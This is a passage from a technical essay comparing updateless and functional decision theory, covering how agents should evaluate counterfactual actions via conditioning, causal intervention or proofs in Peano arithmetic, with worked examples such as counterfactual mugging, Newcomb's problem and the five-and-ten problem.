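However, the example is a weaker objection to conditioning than it looks. Drescher's agent is certain of the payoffs and certain that it maximises utility, so it assigns A6 probability zero, and its expected payoff conditional on A6 is undefined. If it were certain only of the payoffs and gave A6 any positive probability, its expected payoff conditional on A6 would be exactly 6, and it would infer from A6 that it sometimes fails to maximise utility.

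Conditioning misleads the agent if it trusts its own judgement more than its information about the payoffs. Suppose it gives probability 0.001 to choosing A6 by mistake when A6 is worth 6, and probability 0.004 to A6 being worth 8, in which case it would certainly choose it. Conditional on A6, the expected payoff is

(0.001 × 6 + 0.004 × 8) / 0.005 = 7.6,

which beats the 7 it expects from A7. An intervention leaves the probability that A6 is worth 8 at 0.004, so the expected payoff is only 6.008.

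### Calculators on Mars and Venus

Cutting the arrows into a logical output requires a graph with a node for that output. Yudkowsky argued that a causal graph needs such nodes anyway. If two envelopes carry copies of the same letter, one to Mars and the other to Venus, their contents are correlated for anyone who hasn't read the letter. Reading it before the envelopes leave removes the correlation, because in a causal graph two events that don't influence each other are independent once one knows all their common causes.

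If we instead send two calculators, both set to compute 123 × 456, and examine them completely before they leave, someone who hasn't done the multiplication is still unsure what either will display. The two displays are still correlated for that person, because if the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, the one on Mars almost certainly will too. The physical common causes are all known, so they can't explain this correlation. The graph must be missing a common cause, which Yudkowsky identified as the result of 123 × 456. Similarly, an agent that has read both its own source code and the predictor's doesn't yet know its act or the prediction. The two can be correlated in its graph only if they share a node for the output of its calculation.

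This is a good argument that causal graphs need logical nodes, but not that we should use causal graphs in the first place. A joint distribution over mathematical statements, like the table for counterfactual mugging, represents the same correlations without arrows.

### Dai's two answers

Yudkowsky suggested that UDT, combined with TDT, would give every possible universe a fixed weight and a causal graph, and would set the program's output in all the graphs. Dai replied that the causal graphs didn't sound like UDT1 and showed how UDT1 would handle Drescher's example without them.

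In his solution, the world program calls S with a description of the problem and looks up the value of whatever action S returns. To evaluate A6, S runs the world program with "return A6" in place of S, and gets 6. Dai wrote that S is "simply not programmed" to make Drescher's inference, although he added that this assumes the mathematical intuition module works by substitution.

Substitution closely resembles an intervention, because both replace whatever would have determined the output with a constant and rerun the rest. After the replacement, the world program no longer contains any reasoning that would explain why the output is A6, so nobody can infer from it that A6 is better.

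The method only changes the places where the world program calls S. Drescher pointed out that one could write Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes so that the predictor examines a constant, S1, which happens to be the same program as S. Replacing S then doesn't change the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. Drescher agreed that Dai's way of writing the world program was right, but he wanted to know the principle for choosing it. The difficulty is greater for predictors that contain no copy of S. Dai's theory covers these through what he called logical consequences.

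Dai then asked for a problem that UDT1 couldn't solve without causal graphs. Yudkowsky replied that causal graphs might be unnecessary if one could run the whole universe apart from the agent as a program. But the transistors inside a real computer exert a slight gravitational pull on everything outside it, and their states depend on the calculation that the agent hasn't finished, so it is unclear what one would replace with a constant. He therefore wanted to split Dai's module into one part that finds a causal graph, which he admitted was "still magic", and another that applies Pearl's rules to it.

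After reading an article by Pearl, Dai changed his answer. He now said that when the module predicts the consequences of A6, it *should* assume that A6 has higher expected utility than A7. If a very similar agent is about to make the same decision, this assumption lets the module predict that the agent will also choose A6. Once the module has returned its predictions, the program discards the assumption and then calculates their utilities, so the assumption can't cause trouble.

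The two answers describe different modules. The first deletes S's reasons for choosing A6. The second infers from A6 that S had such reasons, and from those reasons what a similar agent will do. Intervening on S's output would block the inference from A6 to S's reasons, whereas conditioning permits both inferences. The second module has an advantage over substitution because it needs no copy of S in the world program, but it lacks the protection that substitution offered.

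Other participants doubted that one could discard the assumption so easily. One asked why the program would predict anything if it already "knew" that A6 was best, and Dai replied that the procedure has no step for considering that question. Another defended a similar idea, that an agent can simulate a version of itself that believes A6 is best without adopting the belief. The response was that this would require exact rules for which conclusions the agent may take from the simulation, and that Pearl's method already has such rules.

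Dai's second answer works for Drescher's example if the module reasons with probabilities. The module's predictions are execution histories, and the history for A6 ends with a payoff of 6 whatever the module assumes about expected utility. A module that reasoned by strict logic, however, could predict the wrong payoff. Its premises about S include the payoffs, so its assumption would contradict them, and from that contradiction it could derive a history in which A6 pays a million. Discarding the assumption afterwards would not correct the prediction.

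Probabilistic predictions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose S must choose between $1 and $100, and taking the $1 also brings a $1,000 bonus if two particular digits of π are both 7. Nobody has calculated the digits, so the module gives this a probability of 0.01, which makes the $1 option worth $1 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $11. But if the module first assumes that this option has the higher expected utility, it may infer that both digits are 7, since that would explain why S prefers the $1, and predict a payoff of $1,001. S then drops the assumption, compares $1,001 with $100, and takes the $1. Over many such problems, S would win the bonus about one time in a hundred.

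A defender of conditioning can attribute this to an error in the module. S has not calculated the digits, so its choice is no evidence about them, and an accurate module would reflect that. If S had calculated them, the module could use the result directly, and the choice would add no further evidence. This resembles the tickle defence of ordinary EDT, which holds that an agent that knows its own motives learns nothing more about their causes from its act. Dai's second answer therefore works when the module models S well enough to identify what S's output could be evidence of. An intervention gives $11 without such a model of S, though it needs a correct graph.

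### Functional decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (TDT), Yudkowsky (2010) developed his proposal by extending causal decision networks to represent the decision-maker as a computation. TDT still updates on observations, so an agent following it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, does not update on observations.

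Yudkowsky and Soares first write down the theory they would like to have:

FDT*(P, x) = argmax_a E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is its observation and V is the utility of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the action a for which the expression is highest. The operator "true" would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities for a scenario in which the sentence holds. They do not know how to define it, so they give the agent a graph G that represents how logical, mathematical and causal facts depend on one another, and use Pearl's operator:

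FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) names a variable in the agent's model, and the agent can use the name without knowing the variable's value. To evaluate an action a, the agent sets this variable to a and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. If the agent had observed y instead of x, it would set FDT(P, G, y). The agent therefore uses its observation to select which output to set, much as UDT1 does, so the two theories differ in how they suppose that an output takes a given value.

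The arrows represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on the same function if they both compute it. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if they were built on opposite sides of the universe. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink, their colours do not depend on each other, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. FDT requires the agent to imagine changes in everything that depends on its decision function and in nothing else.

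In counterfactual mugging, FDT's recommendation depends on the graph. In the earlier table, S and Omega's prediction agree 90% of the time, and the overall probability that Omega predicts payment is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. If an arrow runs from S's output to the prediction, and nothing else connects them, FDT gets the same values as conditioning, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and recommends paying. But if S and Omega's rule of thumb agree only because both depend on some third mathematical fact, setting S's output does not change the prediction, and p and q are both 0.42. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000 × 0.42 = 2,150 and refusing is worth 2,200, so FDT recommends refusing. Conditioning recommends paying in both cases, because the table is the same.

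### What conditioning gets wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT preserves too many correlations when an agent imagines an act, and CDT too few. Their simplest illustration is a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a rational agent took the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *had* taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply have been poorer.

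Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the cosmic-ray problem from Soares and Fallenstein's paper to this choice. An agent can take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, she expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Her belief that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her is correct because she acts on it. Greater accuracy about herself would therefore not help her, though it helped in the example with the digits of π. An FDT agent takes the $100, since her decision has no effect on cosmic rays. They also describe a blackmailer who can exploit EDT agents by arranging for payment to be good news.

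The cosmic ray is a problem for an agent that conditions on her physical act, but not for Dai's version, in which the program conditions on what its source code S returns. A ray can change what the hardware does but not the value of S on a given input. Conditional on S returning "take $100", a ray is no more likely than before, and the expected payoff is close to $100. Dai's choice of proposition thus avoids one of the standard objections to EDT without a causal graph.

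A purely mathematical version of the problem could still arise. A program that gives a very low probability to one of its outputs might treat that output as a sign that its reasoning is unsound, and so expect bad results from producing it. The program would then avoid the output, which would confirm the low probability. Intervening on the output prevents this if the graph puts the soundness of the program's reasoning upstream of the output.

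### Why the theory has another name

Soares has said that he and Yudkowsky did not call their theory UDT or cite Dai much partly because of the disagreement with Dai over causal graphs. He believed this was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author, but said he did not want to speak for Dai.

Soares also said he had tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to include Dai's approach "technically", though the paper did not emphasise it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares do mention an evidential version of FDT, which would maximise

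E(V | FDT(P, x) = a).

They set it aside because they knew of no formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence.

Someone who prefers evidential UDT can still use FDT's formula by choosing a graph with no arrows into S's output. Any joint distribution over a finite set of variables has such a graph. Because there are no arrows to cut, setting the output gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it, as long as the output has a positive probability. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the graph's arrows misrepresent what depends on what. Their disagreement with Dai is then about which graphs are acceptable, which the formula does not specify.

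### Supposing what is mathematically false

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose something mathematically false, that a function which returns A on some input returns B instead, but do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition.

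He sees several ways the calculation could fail. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply everything, including both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

A second difficulty is that the agent's probabilities may become incoherent. An agent that supposes a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic can imply that the function does not have that output. The agent would then be certain of contradictory statements, which violates the standard axioms of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to show that FDT is a proper theory of expected utility. Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies, because Joyce assumes that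 probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

Schwarz also asks what the agent may hold fixed. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent imagines that FDT returns A in the first, can the agent assume that FDT still returns B′ in the second? If not, FDT might recommend an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another.

The graph answers the first of these objections. An FDT agent recalculates only what the arrows lead to, not everything that follows from its supposition, so it never reaches the contradiction. The second objection is no special problem for intervention, since every theory that allows logical uncertainty, including Dai's, has to depart from the standard axioms. The graph also determines what to hold fixed, but only if someone can say which arrows belong in it.

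Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl can infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical arrows. Nobody can change the value of 123 × 456 to see what else changes. Implication doesn't give the arrows a direction either, because two mathematical statements can imply each other. In a later discussion of TDT, Drescher asked what would keep a graph of mathematical facts free of cycles and whether mathematical causation was even coherent. He added that if an agent had a way to work out mathematical counterfactuals, it could apply that method directly to its decision and would not need the rest of TDT.

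One of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparisons shows how hard it is to choose the direction of an arrow between logical facts. They liken FDT having a different output to Fermat's Last Theorem being false, in which case elliptic curves would have different properties. The known proof derives the theorem from a result about elliptic curves, which suggests an arrow from the curves to the theorem. Intervening on the theorem would then leave the curves unchanged. But any counterexample to the theorem would define a curve that contradicts the result, which suggests an arrow from the theorem to the curves.

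They reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is likely a contradiction. An FDT agent's task is also easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general, since it only needs to know how predictions and similar decisions would differ if its own output did. People manage this fairly well, often noticing when someone is predicting them and taking it into account.

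This is a reasonable defence of logical uncertainty, but it does little to support intervention in particular. A mathematician who explores the consequences of a conjecture's negation follows all its implications, as someone who conditions on the negation would. She does not cut it off from the facts that would explain it. The example therefore supports Dai's version at least as well as the interventionist one.

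Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid false mathematics by supposing that it is the kind of agent that chooses A in this situation. Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT, so the supposition is an ordinary contingent one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that this brings the problem back, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine that function giving a different result.

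Their argument is not decisive if the predictor has examined the agent. If the agent had been of a different kind, the predictor would have examined a different agent and made a different prediction, which is an ordinary causal claim. That claim fails for a distant copy that nobody built from the agent or compared with it, because the copy would have been the same whatever kind of agent this one was. FDT is meant to cover such copies. *Notes on Can you control the past* defends this by arguing that "you" should not refer to a single physical instance of an algorithm that runs in many places. But to keep the distant copy's choice tied to its own, the agent has to suppose something about the function they share, which again means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

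## The case that the theory settles neither reading

Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about how the mathematical intuition module should assign probabilities. One can also hold that UDT leaves this open, because it specifies only what an agent does with those probabilities. An evidential theorist and a causal theorist could then each supply their own module.

McAllister specifies a UDT1 algorithm by its inputs, its outputs, the possible execution histories, a utility function and a mathematical intuition M. M is therefore a parameter, like the utility function. UDT isn't evidential just because some versions of M use conditioning, in the same way that expected utility theory isn't hedonistic just because some of the people who use it care only about pleasure.

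*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes Dai's original theory as one in which the agent calculates a policy's expected utility after conditioning on the statement "The algorithm A always follows π." Dai later described it in much the same terms. But this is a claim about where the module's numbers come from, and the rest of the algorithm runs the same way whether or not the claim is true.

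### Every module conditions on some prior

A short proof shows how little the word "evidential" rules out by itself. Take one input X, and let the module supply any family of distributions P_Y, one for each output Y. Give each output a positive weight w(Y) so that the weights sum to 1, and define

P(Y, E) = w(Y) P_Y(E),

where P(Y, E) is the probability that S returns Y on X and that E is the list of execution histories. None of these numbers is negative. For a given Y they add up to w(Y), because P_Y sums to 1, and the weights themselves add up to 1, so P is a probability distribution. It gives output Y the probability w(Y), and therefore

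P(E | Y) = w(Y) P_Y(E) / w(Y) = P_Y(E).

UDT1 therefore ranks the outputs for X exactly as an agent conditioning on them with the prior P would, however the module gets its numbers. The weights cancel, so infinitely many priors give this same ranking.

This includes modules that intervene. In the earlier version of counterfactual mugging where S and Omega's rule of thumb agree only because both depend on a third mathematical fact, FDT sets p and q to 0.42 and refuses to pay. With weights of 0.40 for paying and 0.60 for refusing, the construction gives this prior:

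| | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| S pays | 0.168 | 0.232 |
| S refuses | 0.252 | 0.348 |

An agent that conditions on this table also refuses. But the agent in the example instead believes the earlier table, in which S and Omega agree 90% of the time. It would pay up to 36 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S pays and Omega predicts payment, while the ticket's expected value under the constructed prior is less than 17 cents.

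The module's distributions must average to the agent's overall probabilities, but both cases meet this requirement. With weights of 0.40 and 0.60, the conditional values 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.42, and so do 0.42 and 0.42. Distinguishing the cases requires the agent's probabilities for combinations of outputs and predictions.

The claim that UDT is evidential is therefore trivial unless the prior has to match the agent's actual credences about what S returns and how the world programs run. Dai's phrase about conditioning on "a logically uncertain distribution" makes sense as the nontrivial version of this claim, since he was describing a distribution that represents the agent's uncertainty.

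The opposite claim can be made trivial just as easily. If the graph has no arrows into S's output, setting the output is the same as conditioning on it, so every module also intervenes on some graph. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by requiring the arrows to match the actual dependencies. Neither restriction is part of the 2009 algorithm, and anyone classifying the theory has to add one.

### Choosing a strategy in a game

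Some of UDT's early defenders thought it needed no theory of counterfactuals. In the 2010 LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil tries to separate a simple lesson from Dai's discussion of AI and presents UDT as a way of playing one-player games.

AlephNeil draws a decision problem as a tree. At some nodes nature picks a branch with fixed probabilities, and at others the player picks one. Nodes where the player has the same information belong to one information state, and the player's strategy must be the same at all of them. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging need one more kind of node, where the branch depends on the player's strategy for some information state, even if the player hasn't acted yet. At these nodes AlephNeil imagines "telepathic robots" that look into the player's mind and respond mechanically. Once the strategy is fixed, every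 path through the tree has a probability and ends in a utility. UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she can see that he will pay her once they arrive. AlephNeil gives being left in the desert a utility of 0 and reaching town a utility of 10, with 1 subtracted for paying. The strategy of paying is worth 9 and the strategy of refusing is worth 0, so UDT pays. If the traveller instead waits until he is in town to decide, and discards the branches that don't lead there, he compares 9 with 10 and refuses. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert.

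This calculation doesn't require choosing between conditioning and intervening, because the tree gives a probability distribution for each strategy. In McAllister's terms, the tree serves as the module. This is the best evidence that one can understand and use UDT without taking a side.

However, someone has to draw the tree. AlephNeil considers the smoking lesion, a standard problem for EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. The tree looks like the one for Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, with the lesion in the predictor's place, and under that tree UDT would recommend not smoking. AlephNeil replies that the predictor only reads the player's source code, while the lesion partly determines it. UDT chooses the code from scratch, so it discards the correlation between the lesion and the choice. The right tree then has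 an ordinary chance node where the tree for Newcomb's problem has a robot, and UDT recommends smoking.

One commenter, who otherwise thought the discussion of UDT "spot on", said that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The complaint is fair, because an evidential theorist who believes that the choice is evidence of the lesion would draw the first tree, and a causal theorist would draw the second. Both can then apply AlephNeil's rule, but by that point they have nothing left to disagree about. AlephNeil says that in ordinary Bayesian decision-making, where EDT and CDT diverge, one must "dogmatically" choose between them before the problem is well defined. The same is true of the trees for UDT.

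AlephNeil offers a reason for drawing the trees one way. If there is no difference in principle between a person and a functionally identical automaton, one can replace a robot node with a node at which the player chooses in the same information state. In counterfactual mugging, the player then chooses on both sides of the coin without being able to tell them apart. Paying costs $100 on one side and brings $10,000 on the other. This reasoning is persuasive if Omega runs an exact copy of the player. It gives no guidance if Omega uses a rule of thumb that is usually right, which is also the case where the evidential and causal readings differ. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says openly that, in this shortcut, the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe "by assumption".

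Slepnev later distinguished two theories called UDT. The one he called simple UDT applies when we know the possible histories of a decision problem and where every instance of the agent is in them. He thought it was complete and correct for such problems, and little more than familiar game theory. General UDT applies when the problem doesn't specify where the agent's instances are, so they have to be found. His example was a program running on a computer inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. Some of these grids can run backwards as easily as forwards, so they offer no general notion of cause and effect. The program knows the grid's initial state, which may contain several computers of different designs running the same program, and it has to work out what depends on its own output. Slepnev said general UDT still had many unsolved problems, mostly about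 logical uncertainty and limited computing power.

Simple UDT is neutral between the two readings because whoever sets the problem has already answered the disputed question, but Dai's theory was meant to cover the general case.

### What the world program already decides

Drescher had used an alternative world program for Newcomb's problem to raise the same difficulty. In his program, the predictor examines the constant S1 and the agent takes both boxes. He worried that UDT1 "may covertly beg the question" by starting from a world program that already contains the answer.

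Dai replied that a real AI would not depend on a world program somebody had written for it. It would care about all possible world programs and look for the ones that call it with its current inputs. In the puzzles, one assumes that Omega has given the agent enough evidence to trust Omega's description of the problem.

Another participant argued that the world program is part of the problem description, and that writing the description in English is just as tricky. On this view, if two translations of a description disagree for any possible output of S, the description was incomplete. Drescher answered that his program and Dai's have the same causal structure and the same payoff for whatever S in fact returns, and differ only in the payoff if S returned something else. He considered working out that payoff the main job of a decision theory, so he concluded that the solution was incomplete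 rather than the problem description.

Drescher seems to be right about this. EDT and CDT agree about the physical facts of Newcomb's problem, and a theory that takes the answer to the question they disagree on as part of its input can't be an alternative to either. Dai's reply is adequate for a program that literally calls S. But searching for calls to S isn't enough for anything that only resembles or predicts S, so the module again has to determine what depends on S's output.

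### Proofs in place of probabilities

There is a precise way to fill in the module that uses neither a prior nor a graph. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, developed it from ideas he shared with Nesov. The universe is a program U that returns a utility, and the agent is a program A that runs somewhere inside U and has the source code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

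A() = a → U() = u,

which means that if A returns a, the utility is u. It then takes the action with the highest u. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. To find out which statements have proofs, the agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The design is thus a definition of a good choice and not a practical algorithm.

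In Newcomb's problem, U puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if A() = 1, the output for taking one box, and then pays out according to what A returns. One can prove from U's code alone that A() = 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, treats this proof-based method and the causal-style graph as two ways of making UDT precise. To build the graph, someone has to recognise which physical processes run the agent's algorithm, even if another agent has written it in a different programming language. The graph also needs rules for how a change in one mathematical fact affects others. The proof-based method doesn't require anyone to locate the agent first, because a proof of what follows from A() = a has to trace the effects of that output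 wherever they occur. Soares and Fallenstein both worked on the foundations of UDT, so the fact that they could give it such different forms supports the idea that the name covers a schema.

Their version lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The agent first looks for an action that yields 3 and finds no proof for either action, because its opponent will make the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

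### The five-and-ten problem

The arrow in these statements is the ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. If PA proves that A doesn't return a, it also proves that A() = a implies any outcome. In a simple example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program always returns "Low", and the actions High, Med and Low would bring utilities of 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the utility is 3. If the method examines Med before High, it identifies Med as the best action.

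The problem is more serious if the agent is reasoning about itself. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent takes a five-dollar bill over a ten because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem, and they call such worthless conditionals spurious counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument assumes the agent knows enough about the order of its search to prove that it would find this bad proof first. The bad proof's existence is not enough, because a correct proof about the ten exists too.

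The standard repair, which Nesov suggested, is to have the agent "play chicken with the universe". Before comparing actions, the agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately, which would make the proved statement false. PA proves only true statements, so no such proof exists and the agent never acts on this rule. The rule also ensures that each action has at most one provable utility. If PA proved that taking one box led to $1,000,000 and also that it led to $42, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and PA can't prove that.

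Soares and Fallenstein's agent gets the same protection by searching for the best outcomes first. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another that provably leads to the best outcome. A discussion of Slepnev's later version in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* concluded similarly that some spurious proofs may remain, but only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, starting from the best outcome is the only order that guarantees the best choice. He calls the strategy unappealing because the agent has to cripple its own self-knowledge.

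The repair matters for the schema view because it shows that a module can be free of mathematical errors and still lead the agent to a bad choice. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The program searches for a proof of a statement X: if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. If X has a proof, the program finds it, and the agent checks it and takes action 1. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. So PA can prove that if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, and the agent takes action 1 because of a valid proof.

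Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't use just any "mathematical intuition module" that returns valid arguments. McAllister's conditions on M don't exclude this module, since they allow a module to give probability 1 to each outcome that X describes. So if UDT is a schema, it is incomplete, because its recommendations are only as good as the module used and it doesn't specify how to choose one.

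### Betting on the Past

Proof-based UDT assigns no probabilities to the agent's output, so it might seem clearly non-evidential. People who worked on the two theories discussed this in February 2017, in an online exchange about Betting on the Past, a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P on it, and Alice must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
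|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the earlier state of the world causes Alice to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines her choice, she wins $1 by taking Bet 2 and loses $1 by taking Bet 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

Slepnev said that UDT takes Bet 2 as well. He asked whether the version of EDT that the post's author shared with Oesterheld ever clearly conflicted with UDT, and offered his work on proof-based UDT as a rigorous statement of the theory. The author asked how proofs differed from Bayesian conditioning, since the truth of "if a holds, then o holds" seems to imply that P(o | a) = 1. On that view, proof-based UDT would be "just an elaborate specification" of how to assign conditional probabilities with full logical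 knowledge, before any observation. The author had found no formally specified problem on which EDT and UDT disagreed, leaving updatelessness aside.

Slepnev thought the reverse, that probabilistic reasoning is a special case of proof-based UDT. If a world is deterministic except for one coin toss, one can treat it as two deterministic worlds and give the agent preferences over pairs of outcomes, one from each world. How much the agent cares about each world then represents how likely the coin is to land as it does in that world. He added that one can state such problems in provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what PA can prove, and have a computer solve them. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate the agent's program into that system.

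The author's argument needs two corrections. First, a conditional fixes a conditional probability only if the agent is certain of it. Truth isn't enough, since every conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true. If PA proves that a implies o, and the agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, then it gives probability 0 to "a and not o". Second, this makes P(o | a) = 1 only if P(a) is above zero. If PA rules out a, there is no conditional probability to assign, and that is also when spurious proofs appear. Benson-Tilsen says that in a probabilistic version of UDT, the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes the problem of conditioning on statements of probability 0. In the discussion of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Demski says that playing chicken helps EDT avoid this problem, because it keeps the conditional probabilities well defined.

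With these corrections the argument is sound, and it places proof-based UDT closer to conditioning than to intervention. A provable conditional doesn't indicate which side explains the other. PA proves "if A returns a, then T" exactly when it proves "if not T, then A doesn't return a", even if T is one of the reasons for A's output. The agent can therefore draw conclusions from its choice about the reasons for that choice, which an intervention would not allow.

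The converse is false because an agent can be certain of an outcome given an action without having a proof in PA. Suppose action 2 always brings a middling outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. If the agent is certain that PA proves only truths, then when it conditions on taking action 1, it infers that PA has no such proof. It therefore expects the best outcome from action 1 and takes it.

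The proof-based agent takes action 2. Suppose PA proved that action 1 leads to the best outcome. PA would then also prove that if there is a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But an agent with a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome would take action 1, so PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and the agent gets the middling outcome.

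Slepnev's reply doesn't close the gap either. It moves the probabilities of coin tosses into the agent's preferences, as Dai had already done in 2009 with the weights of the world programs. This leaves the uncertainty about mathematics, which the dispute over UDT concerns. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega's rule of thumb is an ordinary calculation that inspects S's code without running it. A proof-based agent can use its oracle to establish what the calculation returns, which is the same whether or not the agent pays. If Omega predicts refusal, paying is worth 50 and refusing 100. If Omega predicts payment, paying is worth 5,050 and refusing 5,100. The agent refuses in both cases. But an agent that hasn't worked out the prediction, and believes that S and Omega agree 90% of the time, conditions on its output and pays.

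One can describe both agents as maximising conditional expected utility. They act differently because one conditions after settling the relevant mathematics and the other before. Even someone who accepts the evidential reading must therefore specify how much mathematics the module may have settled before the agent conditions, and the 2009 algorithm doesn't specify that either.

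## Choosing one output or the whole input-output map

In counterfactual mugging, only the program's output on "heads" affects the payoff. The urn example has many inputs, but each output contributes separately to the average score, so picking the best output for each list of colours also gives the best input-output map. Neither example tests UDT1 on a problem where the value of one output depends on another.

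Dai had assumed that UDT1 would handle such problems. He often explained its solutions by saying that the program finds the best function from inputs to outputs and then applies it to the input it received. The 2009 algorithm instead ranks only the outputs for that input. Dai expected this to produce the best overall strategy anyway, because the module would account for logical correlations between the program's runs on different inputs. In February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample and proposed UDT1.1 as the fix.

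### Two numbered copies

Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing. Both copies run the same program S and care about their joint winnings, so choosing differently has a utility of 20.

Copy 1 is considering A and needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai argued that neither possible answer helps. If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and the copies get nothing whatever they choose. If it implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both outputs seem worth 20. Copy 1 is then indifferent and might as well return A, but copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A.

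People find the problem easy, and some readers answered that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that they had missed the point. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could find a solution from logical correlations alone, using a method that would also work on other problems.

UDT1.1 begins by putting the input aside. McAllister defines it with a set I of maps f from inputs to outputs, which are the maps the program might be implementing as far as it knows. The module M now takes a map and a list of execution histories, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the list of histories if the program implemented f. The program computes

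EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

for every f in I and finds the map f* with the highest value. On receiving X, it returns f*(X). Finding f* doesn't involve X, so the program can do it once and remember the result.

With two numbered copies, there are four maps, where (A, B) denotes the map that returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. The maps (A, A) and (B, B) are worth 0, while (A, B) and (B, A) are worth 20. Both copies run the same code, so they break this tie the same way and choose the same map. If they choose (A, B), copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

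Dai offered this fix only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. McAllister asked what would happen if Omega labelled two differently programmed agents ♠ and ♣, since they might order the symbols differently and so break the tie differently. Coordination is harder still when preferences differ. In Dai's example, two otherwise identical agents choose between C and D. Both get nothing if they make the same choice. Otherwise, the agent that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each agent prefers a different map, and they have no common utility function for ranking the maps. Dai took the numbered copies as a bad sign for this larger problem, since logical correlation seemed too weak to coordinate even two copies that want the same thing.

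### What UDT1 needs from its prior

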